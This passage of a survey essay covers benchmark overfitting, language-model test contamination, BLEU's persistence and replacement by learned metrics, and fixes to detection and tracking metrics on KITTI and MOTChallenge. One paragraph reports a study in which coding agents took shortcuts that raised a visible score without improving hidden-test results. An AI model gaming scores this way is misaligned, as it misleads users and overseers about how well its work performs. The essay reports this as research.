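A model that was one point better on the old CIFAR-10 test was therefore about 1.7 points better on the new one. The order of the models also barely changed. The top model on the old ImageNet test fell to third on the new one, and AlexNet ranked 64th on both.

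Recht and colleagues favor the explanation that the new images were slightly harder. They had recorded what share of workers picked each image as an example of its class. When they built a test set from the images that workers picked most often, average accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that noise in these shares had biased the match between old and new images. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Overfitting could account for some of that remainder, and Recht and colleagues concede that their method would miss a drop in accuracy that was the same for every model.

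Kaggle normally splits its test data at random, so the private items should be no harder than the public ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was within two percentage points, and the gaps were centred on zero. Of the five contests with larger gaps, one had a non-random split, three had very small test sets, and one used recordings from only seven people.

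Among the top tenth of submissions in the four busiest accuracy contests, the gaps were at most about one point. Many were larger than chance alone would produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but not enough to change the contests' main conclusions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, and many current language-model benchmarks have far fewer.

### Leaked items and training on similar tasks

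These studies concern developers who saw scores on the test items but mostly did not train on the items. Leakage of test items into a language model's training text is an extreme cause of test-set overfitting, and it can happen without any submissions.

Contamination seems to have done little damage to the rankings of older models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the results of 47 public models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, on original and paraphrased versions of 3,691 items from four benchmarks. A model that has memorised an item rather than learned the relevant skill should do better on the original. The models' rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

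A result like this could also mean that the method can't detect leaks, so Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. One of these models fell 17 places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the test items were replaced with paraphrases. The paraphrases didn't reveal models that had been trained on them, and newly written items were needed to detect those. In a simulation, the ranking changed little until contamination gave half the models an advantage of about 16 points on half the items. The estimated advantage was 3.5 points or less in 95% of the real cases.

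Some newer models have a much bigger problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, by giving them a few solved examples and one test question and letting them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered the question and then wrote out other items from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this way, including a typo in one problem. A comparable model from DeepSeek reproduced 9%. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last.

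The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but the reversal in ranking is less certain. The model's HumanEval score falls from 100% to under 4% if it gets no credit for leaked items, which assumes that it could not have solved any of them without the leak. If it could have earned about 70% of the lost points without the leak, it would still rank first, even with its rivals' scores left unadjusted.

AI agents add further ways for test content to leak. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks agents' work with hidden tests, and one of its tasks asks for a harmonisation in the style of Bach without giving the four vocal ranges that the tests check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges when asked to list its instructions. An automatic judge also found signs of knowledge of the hidden tests in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for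 its predecessor. Agents with web access can also find answers online during the test, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, so a benchmark can become contaminated after it is built.

Agents can also overfit in the way the Higgs team did. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents whose users kept pressing them to raise a score on a file that included the correct labels. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agents took shortcuts that raised this score without improving results on a hidden test. Stronger models did so more often. The reassuring results from 2019 may therefore not carry over to agents, although this doesn't show that agents are less scrupulous than people, since Kaggle's contestants could not see the labels.

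Fresh items would expose all of these gains, except those from looking up answers if the new answers are also online. They would not expose gains from training on data that resembles common test tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report using such data. For the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After every model received the same further training on similar tasks, both gaps shrank to about half a point.

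Memorised items are an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had apparently learned how to take that kind of test, a skill that would help them just as much on new questions.

Whether this counts as metric exploitation depends on what MMLU is for. If the score is meant to measure knowledge, practice with the format raises it without adding knowledge. But if people want models that answer multiple-choice questions, the improvement is real. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider such training to be malpractice, and recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them.

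A benchmark can have both leaked test data and a flawed scoring rule. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended abandoning the benchmark because it was increasingly contaminated. A later OpenAI post also blamed the benchmark's design.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

Statistics textbooks tell researchers to leave test data unused until the end. Machine-learning researchers put it online and reused it for years, yet their field progressed rapidly. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) explains this by arguing that the useful product of a benchmark is its ranking of models. Besides ImageNot, he cites the fact that models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and that their order on ImageNet matches their order on many other datasets.

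A simple model from Recht and colleagues shows how this could happen. Give each system $j$ a single skill $s_j$, and let the difficulty of the test items follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Under their assumptions, the system's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Take two systems with skills 2 and 1, and set $\sigma = 1$. If $\mu = 0$, they score 92% and 76%. On a harder test with $\mu = 0.5$, they score 86% and 64%. Both scores fall and the weaker system loses more, as in the ImageNet replication, but the order can't change, because more skill means higher accuracy on any test. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

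Under the model, rankings can also fail when systems have several skills, because a test that draws on a different mix of those skills can produce a different order. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) examined about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. They averaged the models' scores over each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks. Six models came first in at least one combination, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings. Hardt accepts that rankings from multi-task benchmarks are less stable than those of the ImageNet era, and that unequal preparation for the test can distort comparisons between language models.

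Even when rankings stay the same on new test data, they can hide a change in how fast systems are improving, and they don't show whether the metric is the right one. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies compared old and new items under the same metric, so they support only the first of the two inferences that Freiesleben and Zezulka separate. The first is from a score on these items to a score on more items like them, and the second is from the score to the ability that people care about. If a metric favours long answers, the systems that write the longest answers will probably lead on both the old and the new questions.

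If the three invented systems that could decline to answer faced another hundred questions and behaved as they did before, system A would again lead on accuracy, and system C would again lead when each wrong answer loses a point. Both rankings would replicate perfectly, even though one is the reverse of the other.

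## BLEU in machine translation: a metric kept after the evidence turned against it

Comparing a metric's scores with human judgments can reveal flaws in the metric that new test items can't. Machine translation researchers have made such comparisons since 2002, when BLEU was introduced. BLEU soon became their standard metric, and by 2006 they had evidence that it could badly misrank systems. Yet as late as 2020, nearly every paper in the field still reported BLEU, and most reported no other metric.

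### How BLEU scores a translation

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM designed BLEU because human evaluation was slow and expensive, and developers wanted a number they could compute after every small change to a system. BLEU compares a system's output with one or more reference translations written by people. It counts n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words, for $n$ from one to four. The precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference.

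The counts are clipped, which means that an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output that just repeated "the" would have perfect single-word precision against almost any English reference. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

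Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The committee will hold the vote next week", and three systems offer these translations.

| Translation | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee will lose the vote next week | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 50 |
| The committee is holding the vote next week | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 41 |
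| The panel is due to vote next week | 4/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

The first translation is wrong but gets the highest score because it differs from the reference by only one word. The second is right but loses points for "is holding". Most readers would also accept the third, but it shares no run of four words with the reference, so its four-word precision is zero, which makes the geometric mean zero. The fragment "the vote next week" has perfect precision at all four lengths, so only the brevity penalty, $e^{1-8/4} \approx 0.37$, lowers its score, from 100 to 37.

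BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before it computes the precisions, so zeros are rare and many of these mistakes cancel out, but only if the systems being compared depart from the reference's wording about equally often. Papineni's team meant BLEU to use several references, which would give credit to more wordings, but researchers later mostly used one.

ROUGE, BLEU's usual counterpart for summaries, mainly measures the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the system's summary, which is the reverse of what BLEU measures. Like BLEU, it handles paraphrase poorly.

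### What human judges showed

The original case for BLEU was that it ranked five sets of Chinese-to-English translations much as human judges did, and that its scores distinguished human translations from machine ones. In annual contests, NIST, the US standards agency, then checked BLEU's rankings against human ratings.

In the 2005 contest, the Arabic-to-English entry that judges ranked first of seven came sixth on BLEU. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, calculated that BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much of the meaning each translation kept. Without the entry that judges ranked first, it explained 87%. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were statistical systems trained on the same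 texts, and most had been tuned to maximise BLEU.

One sentence in the contest was about an Iranian official who was boycotting a conference. The system ranked second by BLEU left out the boycott, while the edited entry used "will not attend" where the reference used "would boycott". The two translations had similar numbers of matching n-grams, but on five-point scales the judges gave the system's translation twos and threes and the edited one fours and fives.

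The edited entry might have been a special case, so Callison-Burch and colleagues also tested Systran, a commercial system based on hand-written rules. They trained a statistical system on so little data that its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's, and asked three judges to rate 300 sentences from each. The judges rated Systran's translations far higher than its BLEU score suggested. BLEU also puts very weak limits on word order. One 18-token translation from the contest could be cut up and rearranged in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score.

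Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking changes to a single system and for comparing systems of the same type, but not for comparing systems built on different principles. They also suggested revisiting ideas that researchers had dropped because BLEU scores didn't rise, such as adding information about syntax. These dropped ideas are a fairly concrete example of the loss that Lotfi and colleagues worry about, though nobody knows how many of them were any good.

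In the NIST contest, one unusual system made BLEU look worse than it was on the other systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the opposite problem in data from WMT's 2019 metrics task, which compares automatic metrics with human ratings. Almost any metric will score a terrible system below the others, and this alone can produce a high correlation. For English to German, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 across 22 systems but fell to 0.81 when they removed two outliers. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58. The correlation for YiSi-1, which uses a language model to help compare meanings, fell only to 0.92 for German and 0.89 for Kazakh.

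Researchers usually want to know which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also checked 1,362 pairs of systems. Gains of one or two BLEU points, the size papers typically reported, matched a real improvement, as judged by people, about half the time. Even when the gap was between three and five points, people found no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. Newer metrics made fewer errors, including chrF, which works like BLEU but counts runs of characters instead of words. But more than half of each metric's errors were shared by all five metrics in the comparison.

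There was too little data to support the common criticism that BLEU had become less reliable as systems improved. The organisers of the 2019 task had seen correlations collapse when they looked only at the best few systems, which suggested that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues found similar collapses in any small group of systems of similar quality, good or bad, and thought much of this was noise.

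By 2022, other metrics had beaten BLEU in every edition of the WMT metrics task. That year the organisers, Freitag, Rei and colleagues, used the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* to tell researchers to "Stop Using BLEU", arguing that neural metrics were better and more robust.

### Why researchers kept it

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) surveyed 769 papers from the field's main conferences between 2010 and 2020, all of which compared at least two translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. 74.3% used BLEU with no other metric and no human evaluation, and this share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they claimed were better. 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at the surveyed conferences, except in the papers that introduced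 them.

Marie and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers kept using BLEU. Researchers wanted to compare their results with earlier ones. They also felt they knew what a difference in BLEU meant, which they didn't with rarely used metrics. Some reviewers insisted on BLEU. One reviewer in 2017 was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported another metric and no BLEU. The number of alternatives probably also discouraged switching, since a researcher who chose one of 108 new metrics would have had scores that almost nobody else could compare with theirs.

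The coin-flip result from Mathur and colleagues shows that researchers were mostly mistaken in thinking they knew what a BLEU point meant. Marie and colleagues describe a 2020 Japanese-to-English contest in which the NiuTrans system led Tohoku-AIP-NTT by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant gap that most papers would have reported as a clear win. chrF scored Tohoku very slightly higher, and human judges ranked Tohoku first. Lavie and colleagues later estimated from the WMT25 data that a difference of 0.87 BLEU points was usually enough to be statistically significant, but that it took 3.0 points to be 80% confident that human raters would also see a significant difference. They published equivalent thresholds for dozens of newer metrics, partly so that researchers could develop a feel for those scores and stop relying on BLEU.

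The better reason for keeping BLEU was that it let researchers compare scores across papers, but often the scores were not comparable. Before counting n-grams, a program has to divide the text into tokens. It may separate punctuation from words or split hyphenated words, and some researchers also convert everything to lower case. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that common configurations gave scores up to 1.8 points apart, mainly because they treated the reference text differently. That gap was larger than the improvement many papers claimed, and researchers often did not report which treatment they had used. Marie and colleagues scored Tohoku's output from the 2020 contest under several common treatments, and the same translation received scores from 25.5 to 27.8.

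This matters more because, by 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers were copying scores from earlier papers and comparing them with their own, instead of rescoring the earlier systems' outputs.

Post's remedy was a program called sacreBLEU. Users give it unprocessed output, and it handles the reference and tokenises the text as WMT does. It also prints a signature that records the settings, so that two scores with the same signature are comparable. It still computes BLEU, and so still handles paraphrase badly, but a difference between two such scores reflects a difference between the outputs. Adoption was slow; sacreBLEU was becoming more common by 2020, but some papers still copied BLEU scores without using it.

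### Learned metrics

COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, and MetricX, from Google, are each built on a language model trained on text in many languages and then trained further to predict the scores that human raters gave to past translations. Instead of counting matching words, the model represents sentences by something closer to their meaning, so a system need not lose points for wording different from the reference, such as "is holding the vote".

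The widely used 2022 version of COMET converts the source sentence, the translation and the reference into separate lists of numbers, then computes a score from all three. Its training data included human ratings from WMT contests between 2017 and 2019. According to Unbabel, using the source sentence allows COMET to detect errors that a comparison with the reference would miss.

MetricX is trained in two stages, first on ratings of overall quality and then on a mixture that includes ratings made with a more careful method called MQM. In MQM, raters mark each error, and the translation loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one. MetricX therefore predicts something like a penalty, and lower scores are better. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) added artificial examples to both stages to make the metric more robust. This version can score a translation using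 the source, the reference or both. Scoring without a reference is called quality estimation, and it is useful to developers because a system can use it while translating.

Learned metrics had a clear advantage over BLEU for several years. In the English-to-Kazakh comparison, where BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.58, an early learned metric called ESIM reached 0.90. The 2022 verdict favoured neural metrics, and *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, 2024) confirmed from that year's results that they still worked well on translations by large language models.

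The ranking changed in 2025, when Lavie and colleagues measured metrics' system-level agreement with human raters on a scale where 1 is perfect. BLEU scored 0.77, ahead of the 2022 version of COMET and the new MetricX-25, which both scored 0.71. GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a judge, scored 0.85. The baseline, a "sentinel" that is given only the source text and not the translation, scored 0.51.

Several things about that year's test could have hurt learned metrics. The texts were longer and deliberately harder, and the languages were more varied, including some that appeared rarely or not at all in earlier training data. Suspicion was also growing that translation systems had learned to score well on COMET and MetricX in particular.

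### Systems that optimise the metric

Translation developers have long optimised whatever metric they were judged by. From 2003, developers of statistical systems routinely adjusted the settings to get the highest possible BLEU score on a sample. With learned metrics, they can also filter training data, reward the model during training, or choose among several candidate translations when the system is in use.

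Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call the result metric interference. In their main experiment, a translation model produced 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence. They then used a metric to choose one by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate against the others in place of reference translations and selects the one with the best average score. They repeated this with different metrics. BLEURT, in the table, is another learned metric.

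| Output chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's usual method | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 | 42.99 | 44.34 |

Selecting outputs by COMET score raised the COMET score by more than a point. Going by earlier research, people should prefer a system with a gain that large more than 90% of the time. BLEU fell by over four points, but this doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since BLEU penalizes rewording and people in earlier studies preferred translations selected this way. Some of the COMET gain is probably real and some of it is the regressional effect of picking the highest of 20 noisy scores, but neither metric can be used to determine how much each contributes.

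Pombal and colleagues used human ratings from WMT24 to compare a system whose outputs COMET had chosen with several that had not used COMET. They did the same for GPT-4, the best system by human judgment. For the COMET-chosen system, COMET overstated the differences relative to the human ratings. A sentence-by-sentence comparison of COMET with chrF suggested that the distortion was concentrated in about a third of the translations, which got a higher COMET score but a lower chrF score. For most of the rest, the two scores moved in the same direction.

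The usual precaution is to optimise one metric and report another, but this offers limited protection because learned metrics are trained on similar data and share some of the same biases. In the table, selecting translations with either COMET or BLEURT also improves the MetricX score. Language models used as judges have the same weakness. When Prometheus 2, one such model, was used to select the Chinese-to-English translations, its own average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while the COMET score fell.

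Using metrics to filter training data distorted evaluation less. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples, chosen either at random or by one of three quality-estimation metrics. The models trained on filtered data scored higher than those trained on the random sample on nearly every metric. But each filtering metric tended to favour the models trained on its own selection, so the experiment did not show which filter was best.

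They also propose a correction. A program trained on systems that did not use the suspect metric predicts that metric's scores from those of several others. For the system under suspicion, the predicted score replaces the inflated one. On most of the WMT24 language pairs they tested, the corrected scores ranked systems and translations more accurately than the best existing metrics did. The correction assumes that the other metrics are mostly free of the same bias, but the results on related metrics give some reason to doubt this.

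Lavie and colleagues ran a simpler check on the surprising 2025 results. They removed every translation system that might have been tuned to a metric, then measured again how well the metrics agreed with human raters. Most of the remaining systems were general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Untuned systems only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
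| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |

COMET and MetricX recovered, while BLEU and chrF hardly changed. Tuning therefore seems to have damaged the learned metrics, since all the metrics should have improved if the remaining systems had just been easier to rank. BLEU was apparently unaffected because developers had stopped optimising for it. But COMET only matched BLEU, which it had beaten a few years before. The other changes to the test presumably explain the rest of its decline, although Lavie and colleagues could not say exactly how.

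### What translation contests use now

WMT's main translation contest bases its official ranking on human ratings. In 2025 automatic metrics still helped to decide which systems the raters would see, and they produced an early ranking for participants. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that this early ranking might favour systems that used metrics to choose among their own outputs, and states that the human ranking would replace it.

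For 2026 the organisers dropped both roles. In its published rules, WMT (2026) promised human evaluation of every system except obviously broken ones, and no preliminary automatic ranking. Raters were to compare translations against each other (contrastive evaluation). To make this affordable, the organisers planned to choose dynamically which outputs to rate.

BLEU would have worked poorly in this contest even if nobody had optimised for it, because many language pairs no longer have a human reference, and the organisers encouraged translators to edit machine output when writing the remaining references. References had already become a poor standard for some languages. In 2025 the raters ranked the professional English-to-Russian reference between ninth and eleventh out of 19. BLEU's agreement with raters was about 0.15 lower on language pairs with weak references than on pairs where the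 reference ranked first, compared with a difference of 0.03 for GPT-4.1.

WMT still runs a yearly task on automatic evaluation. Its 2026 findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Outside the contest, developers have also begun to use language models as judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on a translation model, drops MetricX and a variant of COMET on the grounds that they no longer agree well with people, and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to rate accuracy and fluency without a reference translation. That is a slightly harsh reading of the 2025 results, given how far MetricX recovered once the tuned systems were excluded.

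Contestants have also started using language models as judges. For WMT26, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generated a pool of candidates for each passage and had language models compare them in pairs in a round-robin tournament. If similar judges also ranked the entries, the interference that damaged COMET could happen again.

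These judges may also be biased. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes one that seems to have scored machine translations edited by people higher than translations that people wrote from scratch. The edited translations may have been better, or a judge without a reference may favor translations that follow the structure of the source and mark down a human translator's freer choices. Earlier work on bidimensional leaderboards, which rank metrics alongside systems, had found that most automatic metrics overrate machines relative to people.

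BLEU is still in use. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026), from one team in WMT26's task on languages of north-eastern India, reports the best BLEU score on nine of 19 translation tasks and the best score on a variant of chrF on eleven. BLEU may be a sensible choice for such languages because it needs only a reference translation, while a learned metric also needs human ratings to learn from. Lavie and colleagues warn that trained metrics do worse on unfamiliar material and tend to mark down translations into languages with little data.

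## Detection, tracking and image generation: how flawed scoring rules were replaced

Computer-vision researchers have also had trouble with flawed metrics, but they changed some of their benchmarks much faster than machine-translation researchers did. The organisers of KITTI, a benchmark of street scenes filmed from a car, corrected their rule for scoring object detectors within five months of a paper that exposed a flaw in it. They later replaced their main metric for object tracking. In image generation, researchers have criticised the standard metric for years but still use it.

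### Average precision and the free point at zero recall

A detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a confidence. On KITTI, a box around a car counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 70%. To score the detector, the evaluation script goes down the list of boxes from the most confident to the least. At each step, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the mean precision over a fixed set $R$ of recall levels:

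$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\; \max_{r' \ge r}\, \rho(r')$$

Here $\rho(r')$ is the precision at recall $r'$. The maximum gives each recall level the best precision the detector reaches at that level or higher. PASCAL VOC, a series of image-recognition contests, used eleven levels (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1) between 2007 and 2010, and KITTI used the same eleven.

The rule is flawed because it includes a recall level of 0. Suppose the test images contain 100 cars and a detector outputs a single box, which is correct. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 1%. At level 0, the rule takes the best precision at any recall of zero or more, which is 100%. The detector's recall is too low to reach the other ten levels, so they contribute nothing. Its AP is therefore 1/11, or about 9.1%, even though it missed 99 cars.

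*Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Simonelli et al., 2019) proposed using 40 levels instead, from 1/40 to 1 in steps of 1/40. The detector with one correct box doesn't reach the new lowest level, 2.5%, so it scores zero. With three correct boxes and no wrong ones, it would score 2.5%. The exact area under the one-box detector's curve is 1%, so its new score is slightly too low, whereas its old score was nine times too high.

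A few unearned points hardly matter to a detector that scores 90%, but they mattered a lot for systems that estimate an object's position in three dimensions from a single camera image, the task Simonelli and colleagues were working on. They listed ten earlier results on KITTI's validation images, and at moderate difficulty nine were below 9.09%, the score a system would get for correctly detecting one car and reporting nothing else. Recall level 0 alone contributes an eleventh of a system's best precision to its score, so the 3.27% scored by a system called OFTNet implies that its precision never got above 36%, even for the boxes it was most confident in.

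On the test images, changing the rule reversed part of the ranking. These are the 3D scores for cars at moderate difficulty:

| System | 11 levels | 40 levels |
|---|---|---|
| MonoDIS, larger training set | 15.12 | 7.94 |
| MonoGRNet | 12.90 | 5.74 |
| ROI-10D | 10.30 | 2.02 |
| MonoDIS, smaller training set | 6.15 | 4.89 |

Simonelli and colleagues built MonoDIS, so they stood to gain from the new rule, which put even their weaker version ahead of ROI-10D. But anyone could check the flaw by arithmetic, and their stronger version led this table under both rules.

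They worked with the street-imagery company Mapillary. In its blog post *Training Machines to Attain a 3D Understanding of Objects* (5 June 2019), the company called the problem a "fundamental flaw" in the benchmark. According to KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the organisers switched to 40 levels on 8 October 2019, credited the Mapillary team, and posted links to the last leaderboards under the old rule.

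No one had to rerun an old system to rescore it, because KITTI's website already gave each entry's precision at 41 recall levels. Simonelli and colleagues had used those figures to compute new scores for competing detectors. *MonoPair* (2020) later took 40-level scores from the website, and its figures for MonoDIS match those Simonelli and colleagues had computed before the change. Detectors from before 2019 still appear in KITTI's table beside recent ones.

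However, the organisers control only the hidden test set. Researchers score their own systems on the validation images, where the old rule lasted longer. *MonoSIM* (2022) went back to eleven levels for one set of experiments because an older system used for comparison had published only those scores. *SpikeSMOKE* (2025) still describes its metric as 11-point AP, but it lists only ten levels, starting at 0.1. This leaves out the free point at 0, so its scores are calculated differently from true 11-point scores.

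KITTI's correction did not change another arbitrary choice, the amount of overlap required for a box to count as correct. Under PASCAL VOC's threshold of 50%, a box that barely qualifies counts as much as a perfect one. COCO, a later benchmark, averages AP over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. Some leaderboards show both this average and single-threshold scores. For example, the instance segmentation table from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) gives the COCO average and separate scores at 50% and 75%.

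### MOTA and HOTA

A tracker has to find the objects in every frame of a video and give each object the same identity label throughout. From 2006 the main metric for this was MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy):

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{FN} + \text{FP} + \text{IDSW}}{\text{GT}}$$

FN is the number of missed objects, FP the number of false boxes, and IDSW the number of times an object's label changes from one detection to the next. GT is the number of true boxes across all frames.

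Suppose a tracker locates one person perfectly in 100 frames but changes the person's label from 1 to 2 halfway through. With no misses, no false boxes and one label switch, MOTA is $1 - 1/100 = 0.99$, even though each label covers only half of the person's route.

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, proposed a metric that checks each label against the whole video. For each correct box $c$, they compute

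$$\mathcal{A}(c) = \frac{\text{TPA}}{\text{TPA} + \text{FNA} + \text{FPA}}$$

TPA is the number of correct boxes with the same label on the same object. FNA counts the object's other appearances, where the tracker missed it or used a different label, and FPA counts the boxes where the tracker put this label on something else. The score is then

$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{c}\mathcal{A}(c)}{\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}}$$

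where TP is the number of correct boxes. (The published score is an average of this over 19 overlap thresholds, much as in COCO.) In the example, each label covers 50 of the person's 100 appearances, so $\mathcal{A}(c)$ is 1/2 for every box and HOTA is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71.

Small changes to the example reveal other problems with MOTA.

| What the tracker does | MOTA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|
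| Label 1 for 50 frames, then label 2 for 50 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| The same video at a tenth of the frame rate | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Label 1 for 40 frames, label 2 for 20, then label 1 for 40 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Two people, each visible in one frame only, get the same label | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The second row shows the same mistake in the same video, but MOTA divides it by fewer boxes. In the third, the tracker switches back to the right label, and MOTA counts the correction as a second error. The flaw in the last row is the easiest to exploit. MOTA has no penalty for giving two people one label, so a developer could raise the score by merging different people's tracks.

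In practice, MOTA mostly measured detection. Luiten and colleagues found that for the top ten trackers on MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos, misses and false boxes outnumbered label switches by about 99 to one on average. Across 175 trackers, a version of MOTA that ignored labels explained more than 99% of the variation in the full score.

They then rescored 37 published trackers. SAS_MOT17, whose designers had focused on keeping labels consistent, rose from 31st under MOTA to 5th under HOTA, while FAMNet fell from 5th to 20th. The top of the ranking changed less, and the leader under MOTA came third under HOTA.

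Luiten and colleagues tested which metric agreed better with people by showing 230 participants pairs of six-second clips for which two metrics gave strongly conflicting results about which tracker was better. Excluding ties, people sided with HOTA over MOTA 62% of the time, and tracking researchers did so 79% of the time. This is decent evidence, but the display drew each track's history as a coloured line, which makes label errors easier to see than in plain video. Luiten and colleagues tried to make detection errors just as visible. As a check, they also compared MOTA with IDF1, an older metric that depends mostly on labels, and people split about evenly between the two.

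IDF1 had been available for years, but no single-camera benchmark had made it the main metric. IDF1 matches each object with at most one of the tracker's labels for the whole video, and correct boxes with any other label lower the score. A tracker could therefore lose points by finding an object in more frames.

HOTA gives detection and labelling equal weight by choice, not to correct an error like the one in AP. Luiten and colleagues acknowledge that different uses need different weights. A driver-assistance system must detect every pedestrian but may have little need to tell them apart, while identities may matter more in sports analysis. HOTA also uses later frames to score earlier ones, which suits recorded video better than a car that must act at once. Luiten and colleagues offer variants of the metric for such cases.

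### How the tracking leaderboards responded

KITTI's organisers began ranking trackers by HOTA on 25 February 2021. KITTI's *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)* says that they recalculated the results of all methods and kept the previous leaderboards online for a time. KITTI's *Multi-Object Tracking and Segmentation (MOTS) Evaluation*, for trackers that outline objects instead of boxing them, reports the same change but gives the year as 2020. This must be a mistake, because HOTA had not yet appeared. KITTI's *Object Tracking Evaluation 2012* records that the organisers also recalculated scores and archived the old table in 2015, when they fixed labels and a bug in their script.

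At the same time, KITTI's maintainers changed how MOTA counts label switches, to match other benchmarks. A KITTI MOTA score from 2020 is therefore not strictly comparable with one from 2022.

MOTChallenge, which runs MOT17, announced on 26 March 2021 that it was "now reporting HOTA metrics". In February 2026 it still ranked MOT17 trackers by MOTA by default, although visitors could sort by any column. The choice makes little difference to the top three, but BYTE_Pub ranked 13th by MOTA and would have ranked sixth by HOTA. MOTChallenge's *MOT20 Results*, which cover more crowded scenes, are also ordered by MOTA. JRDB, a tracking benchmark from Monash University, shows MOTA, IDF1, HOTA and a fourth metric side by side.

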